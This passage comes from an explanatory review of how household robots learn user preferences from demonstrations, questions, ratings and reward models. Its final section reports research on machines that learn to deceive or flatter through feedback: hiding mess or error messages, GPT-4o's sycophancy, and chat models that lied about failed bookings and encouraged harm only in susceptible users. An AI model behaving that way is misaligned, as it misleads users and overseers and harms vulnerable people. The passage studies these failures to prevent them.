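TidyBot depends on the user to think of useful examples, but users don't know what the robot has yet to learn. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the robot asks questions instead. The user wears smart glasses that let the robot see what they are handling. When the user picks up a cup, the program lists household jobs that might involve the cup later, works out which personal facts would change how the robot does them, and drops the facts it has already learned. A language model gives each remaining question two scores from 0 to 2, one for how closely it relates to what the user is doing and one for how useful the answer would be. The program multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest product, or nothing if every product is zero.

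If the user is drinking from the cup, the question "What do you usually drink from this cup?" might score 2 × 2 = 4, while a question about who else may use it might score 1 × 2 = 2. The obvious time to ask about the half-finished tea would be when the user puts the mug down and walks off.

In a simulated home, 18 people tidied three sets of five objects. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, in another it asked its questions afterwards, and in the third it asked during the tidying. They rated each round from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are worse:

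| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to think back to what they had been doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The robot's questions clearly relieved people of working out what to teach, and asking during the task saved them from having to think back. The evidence that asking during the task interrupted them more is weak, and overall workload didn't differ significantly. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred being asked during the task, five afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. One participant realised only when asked that the robot needed to know what a laptop was for. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the answers helped the robot do any later job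 better, and their participants were aged 19 to 33 and mostly familiar with such devices.

A robot can also learn from the person it is helping without asking any questions. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) compares the tasks a user does alone with the tasks they ask the robot to do. A model that interprets images rates each task on 15 demands, such as heavy lifting, reaching overhead, bending down and memory. A simple statistical model then uses these ratings to estimate how likely the user is to want help with a new task. When the user says something vague, the system multiplies this estimate for each possible task by a score for how well the task fits the situation, and offers the two tasks with the highest results.

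The researchers tried this with the request "help me with the laundry". If the user had previously asked for help with things that were high up, the system most often offered to fetch a garment from the top of the dryer. If they had asked for help with bending down, it most often offered to pick up a sock, and if with heavy things, to fetch the detergent. The system made two suggestions in each trial, and at least one was suitable in nine of ten trials for the first kind of user and in all ten for each of the others. Without the model of the user, neither suggestion involved the right kind of help in seven trials for users who wanted help with high things and six for those who wanted help with heavy things.

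Each answer took about a minute, which is a long wait during a household chore. Three faster settings took 20 to 24 seconds but gave suitable suggestions in only eight, ten and seven trials. Aliasghari and Nejat haven't yet run a user study.

PARAssist can also lack a relevant feature. It describes tasks by how demanding they are, so if somebody waters the plants because they enjoy it, the system can only infer that they don't need help with light, easy tasks. It would then be less likely to offer to clear a plate.

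### Finishing the job and doing it the user's way

A robot that knows the household's rules still has to act on them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, test this separately from whether the robot can do the task at all. Their benchmark has 312 simulated tasks, most of which pair an ordinary job with a preference stated in words. If the job is to put a mug on the table, the preference might be about:

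- *motion*, such as keeping away from one part of the table
- *skill*, such as placing the mug with its handle facing outwards
- the *user's profile*, such as wanting to protect the table, which means using a coaster.

Each attempt gets one score for finishing the job and another for satisfying the preference. The second score can be 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and is always 0 if the robot doesn't finish. Of the six base policies tested, the strongest, π0.5, finished nearly every job but acted as if no preference had been given, a failure that a benchmark counting only finished jobs would have missed. It finished 97.6% of jobs without a preference, 97.5% of those with a motion preference and all of those with a skill preference, but its satisfaction scores were only about a quarter of the maximum.

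Further training on demonstrations helped a great deal, as long as nothing in the room changed. These are π0.5's average satisfaction scores, as percentages of the maximum:

| Preference | Before training | After training | After training, in a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 24 | 85 | 43 |
| Skill | 25 | 77 | 27 |
| User profile | 19 | 85 | 21 |

In a new layout, performance on skill and profile preferences fell almost to its starting level. When the task was new too, performance stayed low even with more training data. The policy seems to tie a preference to the room where it saw it. Two findings support this. Giving more demonstrations per layout worked less well than spreading the same number over more layouts, and less well than adding demonstrations of the same jobs without the preference. Those added demonstrations show the policy which part of the movement is the preference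 and which is the job.

Teaching a robot preferences can also make it worse at jobs it could already do. A policy that first learned ordinary jobs and then preferences finished only 52% of the jobs without a preference. Training on a mix of both kinds of demonstration kept this at 91%, but the resulting policy succeeded on 67% of jobs with a motion preference, compared with 90% for a policy trained only on preferences.

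Preferences are also hard to combine and separate. After learning two preferences separately, the policy scored 25% when it had to satisfy both. In another test, it learned one preference both alone and combined with a second. When it then had to follow only the second, it finished 37.5% of the jobs and its satisfaction score was zero. This resembles credit assignment, because the demonstrations show a single movement without marking which part was for which preference. A family would run into this if the robot had learned "carry it low and keep it upright" for mugs and now only had to keep a vase upright.

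When the preference was incompatible with the job, the policy did the job in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in the rest. For example, a user who wants the post left alone might tell the robot to clear everything off the table. A person would ask which they meant, but a policy that has only learned to imitate may do something in between that satisfies neither the request nor the preference. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a robot could notice the conflict and ask.

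The results are for simulated robots and for preferences that somebody states outright and a computer can check. Robots would probably do worse in homes, because the benchmark has more than 100 demonstrations per task on average and a family will provide far fewer. It makes sense for the manufacturer to train robots to follow many kinds of stated preference in many rooms, so that the family only has to say which preferences it has.

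### Finding out what the robot has concluded

A user can correct a robot's wrong conclusion only if they know about it. In the *EgoAsk* study, the robot answered each piece of teaching with "Okay, I've remembered it", and one participant complained that they couldn't tell from this what the robot had remembered. A reply such as "I'll leave mugs on the table if there's still something in them" would have been more useful.

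TidyBot's rules are already sentences, so the robot could read them out before it starts, and the user could object to one like "leave papers and drinks". But a correct sentence doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, as π0.5 received all the preferences in words and mostly didn't follow them.

A preview of the robot's next movement shows what the robot will do, and some participants in the study by Merker and colleagues liked having something definite to improve. But after watching the robot, they often picked the wrong feature to correct. If the gripper passes close to the laptop, a person can't tell from the movement whether the robot has ignored the laptop or is trying to stay away from someone on the other side. A preview also covers only the situation in front of the robot, so if all the mugs are empty, it can look perfect without showing how the robot would carry a full one.

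The user could instead choose the situations. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to build something like a driving test for robots, with as few questions as possible. They call a policy π aligned to within ε if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε,

where both values use the user's reward function. In other words, the robot never falls more than ε short of the best possible policy.

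Suppose the user gives one point for clearing a plate and subtracts two for clearing an unfinished drink. The robot has learned its own weights, p for plates and d for drinks, and the user asks it to compare outcomes:

1. Is clearing the plate better than leaving it? The right answer requires p > 0.
2. Is leaving the drink better than clearing it? This requires d < 0.
3. Is leaving both better than clearing both? This requires p + d < 0.

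A robot with p = 1 and d = −0.5 passes the first two questions and fails the third. It would sacrifice somebody's tea if that were the only way to get the plate off the table. The second question is unnecessary, because any robot that passes the first and third must have a negative d. Brown and colleagues shorten their tests by removing such questions.

Brown and colleagues prove that a short test of this kind can verify that a robot is exactly aligned with its user if the robot always acts on its reward function and that function is a weighted sum of the same features as the user's. If the user can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time. In a simulated driving task with simulated people, they condensed 100 comparisons into a six-question test that classified every reward function correctly. In a pilot with real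 people's answers, the test was right 72% of the time, which is too unreliable to certify a robot. The errors probably come from mistakes in the answers used to build the test.

The assumption about shared features is the weak point in a home. A robot with no feature for "half full" might pass every test involving plates, post and drawings. A family could find this gap by putting a half-full mug beside an empty one and watching what the robot does. Choosing such tests deliberately works better than picking them at random, because a robot that goes wrong in one situation out of 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten random tests.

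### What counts as typical

The prior knowledge that saves the user so much teaching describes how most people live. Suppose a user likes to drink yesterday's tea cold, and the robot starts with a 99% probability that cold tea is rubbish. The user says "leave it". If the robot again assumes that 14% of verdicts are wrong, its probability that this user wants the cold tea changes as follows:

| Times the user has said "leave it" | Starting at 1% | Starting at 50% |
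|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 86% |
| 2 | 28% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 99.6% |

Even if the robot treats each objection as independent evidence, the user loses two mugs of tea before it concludes that they probably mean it. The robot is also unlikely to ask beforehand, because at a starting probability of 1%, a question about cold tea would yield only about 0.02 bits, far below the 0.2 bits that the earlier example required to justify taking up the user's time. It is therefore least likely to ask about rare preferences, even though unusual households need it to ask about them.

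The systems in this section could fail people with unusual preferences. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense and acknowledges that this breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. ASQ's language model keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it, and discards uncertain cases. That spares most users some pointless questions, but it can discard an unusual user's main concern before the robot sees any demonstrations. Good average scores can hide this problem. In 86 of TidyBot's 96 scenarios, people sorted things at least partly by category, such as shirts in one place and socks in another, so a robot could do very well on the benchmark but badly in a home where the family sorts its things by who gave them.

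The mistake is harder to notice when the explanation is fluent. A guest or a tired user may well agree to "I clear away cold drinks to keep the table tidy" because it sounds reasonable.

A household robot should therefore treat what its user has told it differently from what it has guessed. "Leave my cold tea" should override the general rule from the first time the user says it, and the robot can store it as an exception without estimating how many other people want the same. The robot could also ask a few questions each month about things it is already sure of. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter before it requests any demonstrations. That would help with unusual wishes only if the robot asked before the language model discarded the unusual features.

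## Carrying out long household tasks

A robot that has learned what its user wants can still fail to do it, because a chore has many steps and any of them can go wrong. If clearing the table takes 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it finishes the chore 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 390. Short laboratory tasks, such as pressing a button or following a ball, have so few steps that they barely show this problem.

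The calculation assumes that a slip at one step doesn't affect the others. In a real kitchen, a crooked plate in the dishwasher leaves less room for the next one. The robot may then face a situation that its training never covered, where another slip is more likely. Researchers call this *compounding error*. If the robot notices and corrects half of its slips, its success rate over the 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%.

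### One "bad" for ten minutes of work

Long chores also make feedback harder to interpret. Suppose the robot takes ten minutes to clear the table and picks a new movement every second. The user comes back, finds the tea gone and says "bad". Any of the 600 movements could have caused the complaint. TAMER applies feedback only to roughly the last second of movement, so it would penalize whatever the robot did last, such as hanging up the cloth. Spreading the penalty evenly would discourage hundreds of movements that were fine.

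Singling out one movement in 600 takes log₂ 600, or 9.2 bits, and a "bad" carries at most one. The user would have to judge at least ten clean-ups to supply that much information. A robot that adds up rewards has a further difficulty, because with a discount of 0.9 per step, praise at the end counts for practically nothing at the beginning. Both problems shrink if the robot treats "pick up the plate" as one decision instead of thirty:

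| One decision is | Decisions in ten minutes | Fewest verdicts to find one mistake | Weight of final praise at the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-second movement | 600 | 10 | Practically 0 |
| A 30-second skill | 20 | 5 | 0.14 |

Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, built a system called SEED around this idea. Their robot arm came with ready-made skills, such as picking, placing and pushing, and had to learn which one to use and where:

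1. The robot proposes a skill, and a screen shows the spot where it would apply it.
2. The trainer presses a key for "good" or "bad".
3. The robot carries out the skill only if the answer was "good".
4. A network learns to predict the trainer's verdicts, much as in TAMER, and the policy shifts towards skills with better predictions.

Nearly all the early proposals are bad, so the program learns from equal numbers of good and bad ones to keep the bad examples from outweighing the few good ones.

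The arm learned three real tasks from scratch: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy in a drawer and closing it, and cooking a hot dog. To cook the hot dog, it had to put a skillet on the stove, a sausage in the skillet and then the sausage in a bun. With the same amount of feedback, TAMER never completed any of the three tasks. Each skill took about 100 low-level steps, so TAMER's trainer had to judge far smaller pieces of behaviour.

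The difference is large, but only one person trained the robot on each real task. Each person did so twice, and the second attempt went much better than the first. Hiranaka and colleagues think this was because the trainers had learned to give better feedback. In the simulated tests, a program gave the feedback instead of a person.

Showing users the plan first would work well in a home, because they could say "bad" before the gripper reached the mug. But feedback on a whole skill can't teach the robot to set plates down more gently, because engineers had fixed how each skill moved. "Good" meant only that the robot had chosen the right skill and the right place to use it.

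### Asking how far the robot has got

A user can also narrow down a mistake by reporting progress. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how complete a task was, from 0 (not started) to 100 (finished). Suppose a user rates progress every two minutes while the robot clears the table, giving 20, 45, 30, 60 and 80. The fall from 45 to 30 places the mistake between minutes four and six, which narrows the search from 600 movements to 120.

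Rewarding progress also protects against the loops that praise can create, because a robot that puts a plate back on the table loses whatever reward it gained for lifting the plate. Yu and colleagues give an example of a similar loop, in which a cleaning robot keeps dropping dirt to collect points for cleaning it up.

In one of their studies, 36 people watched a robot make tea in five ways. Half reported progress after each step, and the other half rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100. These are the average answers at the last step:

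| What the robot did | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup on to the table instead of placing it, but made the tea | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred with nothing | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

A robot would need to learn from both ratings and progress reports. The last row shows how a rating at the end of a chore can mislead it. People gave the robot 91 because its latest movements looked fine, even though there was no cup. In the second row, dropping the cup hardly changed the progress reports, so a robot that learned only from progress would not learn to stop banging the crockery.

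Reporting progress took no longer than giving ratings, and Yu and colleagues found no difference in workload. They then recruited 40 passers-by with no experience of robots to steer an arm that put toppings on ice cream. Each participant watched a replay of their own attempt and judged it at ten points. Every failed attempt ended with a progress report below 90, and people's progress reports varied less than half as much as their ratings. This is good evidence that ordinary people can give such feedback. Yu and colleagues didn't train a robot on it, so whether it speeds up learning is still unknown.

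### Cutting up the recordings

Few users would report progress every two minutes for months. A model that watches the robot could do it for them. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, put together a collection of recordings with more than 375,000 progress labels, including negative ones for situations worse than the starting point. They trained a model on most of these recordings and kept the rest for testing. The model cuts each recording of the robot's work into four kinds of segment:

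- *progress*, such as carrying a plate to the dishwasher
- *idling*, such as hovering over the table
- *failure*, such as knocking over the mug
- *recovery*, such as standing the mug up again.

The program then keeps only the progress and recovery segments, and the robot learns to imitate them. A single rating for the whole recording can't separate these segments from the mistakes. If the robot knocked over an empty mug, picked it up and finished the job, a "good" rating would train the robot to knock over mugs, and a "bad" rating would waste a useful example of recovering.

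Zhai and colleagues combined these segments with corrections from people who took control when the robot got into trouble. They compared this with training on the corrections alone, using the same number of corrections and the same starting policy in each round. The table gives success rates at the end:

| Laboratory task | Before | Corrections alone | Corrections and segments | Corrections collected |
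|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a fridge | 20% | 60% | 80% | 443 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 60% | 90% | 302 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 70% | 95% | 652 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | 230 |

The first three tasks took two rounds. After one round with the fridge, the robot succeeded more often but took 85 seconds instead of 72, because the corrections had taught it to recover from mistakes but not yet to avoid them. After the second round, it took 67 seconds.

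These are impressive gains on tasks that resemble kitchen work, but the fridge task alone took 443 corrections by a skilled operator. In a separate test, the cutting model correctly judged whether a recording ended in success only 84% of the time. A general vision-language model did slightly better at 87%, but it was much worse at spotting failures, so a household robot using it would keep reporting that it had finished when it hadn't.

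### Reward models that arrive ready-made

A reward model trained on many tasks could score the robot's attempts without feedback from the user. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates at each moment how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete.

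In a successful recording, elapsed time can serve as the progress label, so the halfway point counts as 50%. This doesn't work for failed recordings, because a robot may get most of the way and then drop everything. Liang and colleagues therefore show the model two recordings and train it to pick the one in which the robot did the job better. They create more comparisons by pairing a recording with the wrong instruction or playing part of a successful one backwards.

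Liang and colleagues found that the comparisons made the model much better at ordering failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes it had never seen. Its score was 0.31 when they trained it on progress alone, 0.54 when they added comparisons, and 0.64 when they also added failed recordings. If there were no ties, that would mean it put about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs in the right order.

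A robot arm then practised with the model's scores as its rewards. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% on one task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a task with two stages. People only had to put the objects back between attempts. With an earlier reward model, the arm reached 55% on the first task and 20% on the second, partly because that model often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object.

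In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models, one to estimate progress, one to detect whether a task is complete, and one to identify which of two moments is closer to the goal. In simulation, practising with the progress model raised a robot's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%. This gain is about as large as the standard deviation between test runs of the original policy, so it is only weak evidence that the practice helped.

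Their tests on real robots are more convincing. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them with the progress model, and trained the robot to imitate the best ones:

| Task | Before | With the trained progress model | With the same model before its robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 57% | 45% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 55% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 62% | 18% |
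| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 88% | 95% |

Training a robot on inaccurate scores can make it worse at a task. The robot had opened the drawer in nearly half its attempts, but after it learned from the untrained model's scores, it succeeded in fewer than one in five. A family might notice the robot getting worse with practice without knowing that the scores were the cause.

Each group's reward model did best in most of that group's own tests, so it is hard to say which is best. Zhai and colleagues report an average error in estimating progress of 21.1 for Robometer and 7.6 for their own model. Wu and colleagues had robots practise in simulation and got 57.4% with Robometer and 58.9% with their own model.

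Long chores are difficult for these models too. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on eight frames at a time, which would be about 86 seconds apart in a ten-minute recording. By the end of the chore, those frames might not show the robot pouring away the tea. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss important past events in very long tasks.

A more basic problem is that the models learn what finishing a task usually looks like. In most recordings of somebody clearing a table, taking away a mug is progress. A user could say "clear the table but leave my tea", but these experiments tested only whether a robot had done the named task, not whether it had respected a family's exceptions. A general reward model could therefore spare the user from judging grasps and spills, but the user would still have to teach the robot exceptions such as this.

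### Getting better after delivery

Engineers can also improve a base policy with data collected while the robot works. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company that develops base policies, introduced a method for this called Recap. The company reports that training on demonstrations easily gets a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Recap therefore adds two stages, in which people first correct the robot while it works and the robot then practises on its own.

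*π∗0.6* (2025) describes the resulting policy, which learns from both good and bad actions. A second network estimates how far the robot is from finishing the task. The program uses these estimates to calculate each action's advantage, the quantity COACH is designed to estimate from the user's praise, and then labels the action by whether its advantage exceeds a set threshold.

Suppose the network predicts that the robot will need another 60 seconds to clear the table. The robot spends five seconds lifting two plates together, and the estimate falls to 50. This saves five seconds, so the action's advantage is +5. If the robot had instead spent those five seconds knocking over the mug, and the estimate had risen to 70, the advantage would have been −15. With a threshold of 0, only the first action is labeled "better". The policy learns which actions go with each label, and when the robot is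 working, the program always gives the policy the "better" label so that it chooses that kind of action. HELP, by contrast, discards failed segments because Zhai and colleagues found no reliable way to learn from them with their training method.

Amin and colleagues (2026) report that the policy folded varied laundry in real homes for hours at a time, assembled boxes in a factory and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Even with half as many failures, a robot that had failed on a third of its attempts at a chore would still fail on one in six.

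Data from working robots also helps. According to Physical Intelligence, adding recordings from Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, to the policy's early training halved the number of times a person had to intervene per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence also announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. This should help a robot remember which mugs it has already checked.

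The people who provide this feedback are mostly trained operators, not residents. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the corrections behind π∗0.6 by steering the robot remotely. In their own system, one operator with a virtual reality headset corrects twelve robots, while a second walks among them, calls for help when a robot is about to fail, and puts the objects back. The first operator needs weeks or even months to learn to steer well.

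That arrangement would be hard to use in private homes. A remote operator could oversee robots in several homes at once, but the resident would have to mop up the tea. Recap's labels could in principle come from a resident saying "good" or "bad", but an operator's correction gives the robot more to learn from because it shows what to do instead.

### What home robots do now

In September 2026, Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, reported that its robot had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% without the company's data on human behaviour. If each trial had consisted of 20 equally difficult steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 89% to 97%. This is a large advance by Figure's own account, but a robot that fails at 44% of its jobs still needs somebody at home to check on it.

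1X, another maker of humanoids, began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025 and planned the first deliveries for 2026. For chores NEO couldn't do by itself, owners could book a session in which a 1X employee would see through the robot's cameras and guide it. The company would also get training data from these sessions. Owners could declare parts of the home off limits and have people blurred in the video.

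As 1X presented it then, owners would mainly request chores by voice or in an app and approve the remote sessions. This would give them a say in what the robot does and who can look into the house, but it is very different from teaching the robot through praise. The company's employees would also learn a good deal about the household.

Weave says it ships robots to new customers every week. Folding laundry is a sensible place to start, because a badly folded shirt does no harm and the robot can try again.

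### Learning without breaking things

A robot that learns by trying things out will sometimes try something harmful. Suppose it experiments with 1% of its 600 movements each time it clears the table, and one experiment in 100 breaks something. That comes to 0.06 breakages per clean-up, or about 22 a year if it clears the table daily. Researchers can have the robot practise with plastic cups in a laboratory, but few families would accept that many breakages at home.

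Checking the robot's plans first makes learning safer, though not safe. Hiranaka and colleagues counted every time they had to press the emergency stop or reset the scene by hand because something had gone wrong. They compared SEED with a robot that used the same skills but learned from a hand-written score:

| Task | SEED, violations per decision | Hand-written score, violations per decision |
|---|---|---|
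| Sweeping up a toy | 1.11% | 8.50% |
| Putting a toy in a drawer | 0.40% | 1.19% |
| Cooking a hot dog | 0.51% | 3.54% |

At SEED's rates, a chore with 20 decisions would have an 8% to 20% chance of at least one violation. If the count of decisions includes proposals that the trainer blocked, the rate per skill carried out may be higher. TAMER's rates, 0.25% to 0.49%, are per low-level step rather than per skill. Over the 100 or so steps of a typical skill, they add up to an average of a quarter to a half of a violation.

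A general reward model can't replace a person here. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't detect contact forces or whether a grip is secure, and that they didn't train it to recognise dangerous situations. A robot that squeezes a glass too hard could therefore keep getting high scores until the glass visibly cracks.

Because rewards can offset penalties, some limits have to stay outside the learning altogether. Otherwise a child who cheers every time the robot swings a pan past at full speed could teach it to keep doing so. The designer can prevent this by restricting the choice of actions:

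a = the action in A_safe(s) with the highest Q̂(s, a).

Here Q̂ is the robot's estimate of how good each action is, and A_safe(s) is the set of actions permitted in state s. Feedback can change Q̂ by any amount, but it can't add a forbidden action to the set. A user should be able to tighten the limits, for instance by ruling out the stove, but positive feedback should never loosen the limits that protect people.

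Such limits are only as reliable as the sensors they depend on. A rule to stay half a metre from children fails if the camera doesn't see the child behind the chair, but a cap on speed and force still reduces the harm. The safest limits will also make the robot slower and leave some jobs undone, which seems acceptable in a kitchen. The robot can still learn a lot within those limits, such as where each plate goes and which mugs to leave.

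### Teaching in a home over several visits

Most of what researchers know about how untrained people teach robots comes from single sessions in laboratories or online. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to study this in the Aware Home, a realistic house at Georgia Tech. They have published the study design but no results yet, and they don't say how many people will take part.

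The participants will be people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives, friends and neighbours. None will have a background in robotics or computer science. They will teach two robot arms by guiding them through movements, so the study is about demonstrations rather than praise.

One group will come three times. On the first visit, they will practise splitting tasks into skills and watch videos of how an expert does it. On the second, they will teach new tasks with three kinds of help: comments on their plan from a language model, a preview of the robot's movement in augmented reality, and a replay on the real robot. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. The other group will skip the first visit, so comparing the groups should show whether the training is worth the time.

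Moorman and colleagues will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how hard people find the teaching, and how closely their expectations match what the robot then does. The last measure matters especially for long chores, because a user who wrongly believes the robot has understood an instruction will leave the room. Participants will have no robotics expert to advise them, just as they wouldn't at home. But three visits are few compared with months of ownership, during which a user's standards would rise and their patience might run out.

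## Where pleasing the user differs from serving the household

A user who leaves the room can judge only what they find when they come back. If the table is clear, they will probably say "good", whether the robot put everything in its place or pushed it all into the nearest cupboard. A robot can also get positive feedback without helping if it flatters its user, changes what the user wants, or satisfies four members of a family at the expense of the fifth.

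### A clear table and a full cupboard

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a machine learns from comparisons when people see only part of what it did. They assume that people form a belief about what happened and judge by the return they expect under that belief. The learning program treats them as if they had seen everything. Instead of the true return G(s) of a stretch of behaviour s, it therefore learns

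G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), where the sum runs over everything that might have happened.

Here o is what the person sees of s, and B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to s′ having happened.

Suppose a user would give 10 points for having everything put away, 4 for a half-cleared table and −2 for a cupboard full of dirty plates and damp post. Putting things away is slow, so the robot finishes in time on only 60% of days, but it can always clear the table by filling the cupboard. The user can't see into the cupboard and thinks there is a 10% chance that, when the table is clear, the mess is in there. The user would therefore give a clear table 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8 points. The robot could also end each successful clean-up with a tour of the kitchen to show where everything went. This would remove all doubt but lower the score by 3 points, because the user finds the tour tedious.

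| What the robot does | True average | Apparent average if the user is 10% suspicious | Apparent average if the user is 40% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts things away | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Fills the cupboard | −2 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Puts things away and gives a tour | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The robot learns the behavior with the highest apparent average. A trusting user teaches it to fill the cupboard, and a suspicious one teaches it to give tours. With these numbers, no level of suspicion would teach it to put things away quietly, which the user would like best.

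Lang and colleagues call filling the cupboard *deceptive inflation*, because it makes the user overestimate the robot more and makes the robot look better. They call the tours *overjustification*, because the robot does a worse job to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the person, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults. A robot can learn to deceive from the verdicts it gets, without intending to. In their example, a software assistant learns to hide the error messages from a failed installation. They also mention an early case in which people judging a simulated robot hand misread its movement.

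One remedy is to tell the learning program what the user can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated person. The standard method failed all four, while the corrected one found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But feedback on a clear table reveals only the average of 8.8. A user who gave 8 points for putting things away and 16 for filling the cupboard would have the same average (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 16), so the robot might still fill the cupboard. The program also has to know how suspicious each user is. Small errors in this estimate do little harm, but only if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

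In a home, it would be easier for the user to open the cupboard now and then. If the user checks after more than one clean-up in six and the robot learns from the average verdict, putting things away quietly scores higher than either alternative. The robot must not be able to predict the checks, or it could learn to put things away only on those days. The robot could send photographs of the shelves instead, but then it would be choosing what the user sees. Lang and colleagues do not analyze machines that report on their own results. Chat assistants are such machines, and they provide most of the evidence on what happens in that case.

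### Learning to flatter

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. A shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

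OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' reactions. Developers of household robots could make the same mistake, because asking users whether they approve of a robot is a poor way to find out that it has learned to seek approval.

The case involves a huge number of real users, but the account is OpenAI's own. The company had also changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

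Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the ratings separately. They took small chat models that already had safety training and trained them over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one task, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea because of the weather.

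In another task, users asked for support with something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. When only 2% of the users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them. It still gave everyone else sensible advice.

To see why such a small minority matters, suppose that 98 of 100 users give +1 for sensible advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. The table shows the total rating for each policy.

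| Policy | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 98 − 2 = 96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 − 98 = −96 |
| Encouragement for the two, sensible advice for the rest | 100 |

The 98 sensible users lose nothing when the model treats the other two differently, so their ratings don't discourage it. Adding more sensible users makes the targeting harder to notice but no less rewarding.

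Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference, even at three quarters of the total, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of it instead, which is harder to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the harmful models often scored the same as before training, including when only 2% of users were susceptible.

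The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers designed the simulated users' weaknesses. They say the simulated feedback is not typical of real users in every task, but find it plausible for certain small groups of users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. That study supports the general mechanism, but not the more extreme behaviour.

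The same thing can happen to a robot that learns from approval if it can raise approval without doing a better job. A talking robot that often chips glasses could learn to ask whether the family needs the good ones tonight. A silent one could learn to do the chores people notice and skip the others, or to ask for a rating right after bringing someone a cup of tea.

A kitchen offers some protection, because a robot can't easily persuade a user that the mug is still on the table when it is in the dishwasher. A single household also supplies little feedback. Williams and colleagues generated 12,800 starting situations for the booking task. If a robot needed that many ratings to learn something similar, a family giving three a day would take nearly 12 years. A manufacturer pooling feedback from 1,000 such homes would have enough in five days. Pooling is therefore the greater danger, especially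 if the manufacturer uses the feedback to train how the robot talks. However, a robot in one home lives with its users, so it doesn't have to work out who is susceptible from a few lines of text.

Manufacturers could use likes to teach the robot where the plates go but not what to say to people. They could also judge the robot by results that its words can't affect, such as how many plates it has chipped. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if users' ratings looked good. More attention to the long term would discourage tricks that users come to regret. But it would also give a machine more time to improve its score by changing what its users want.

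### Wishes that change

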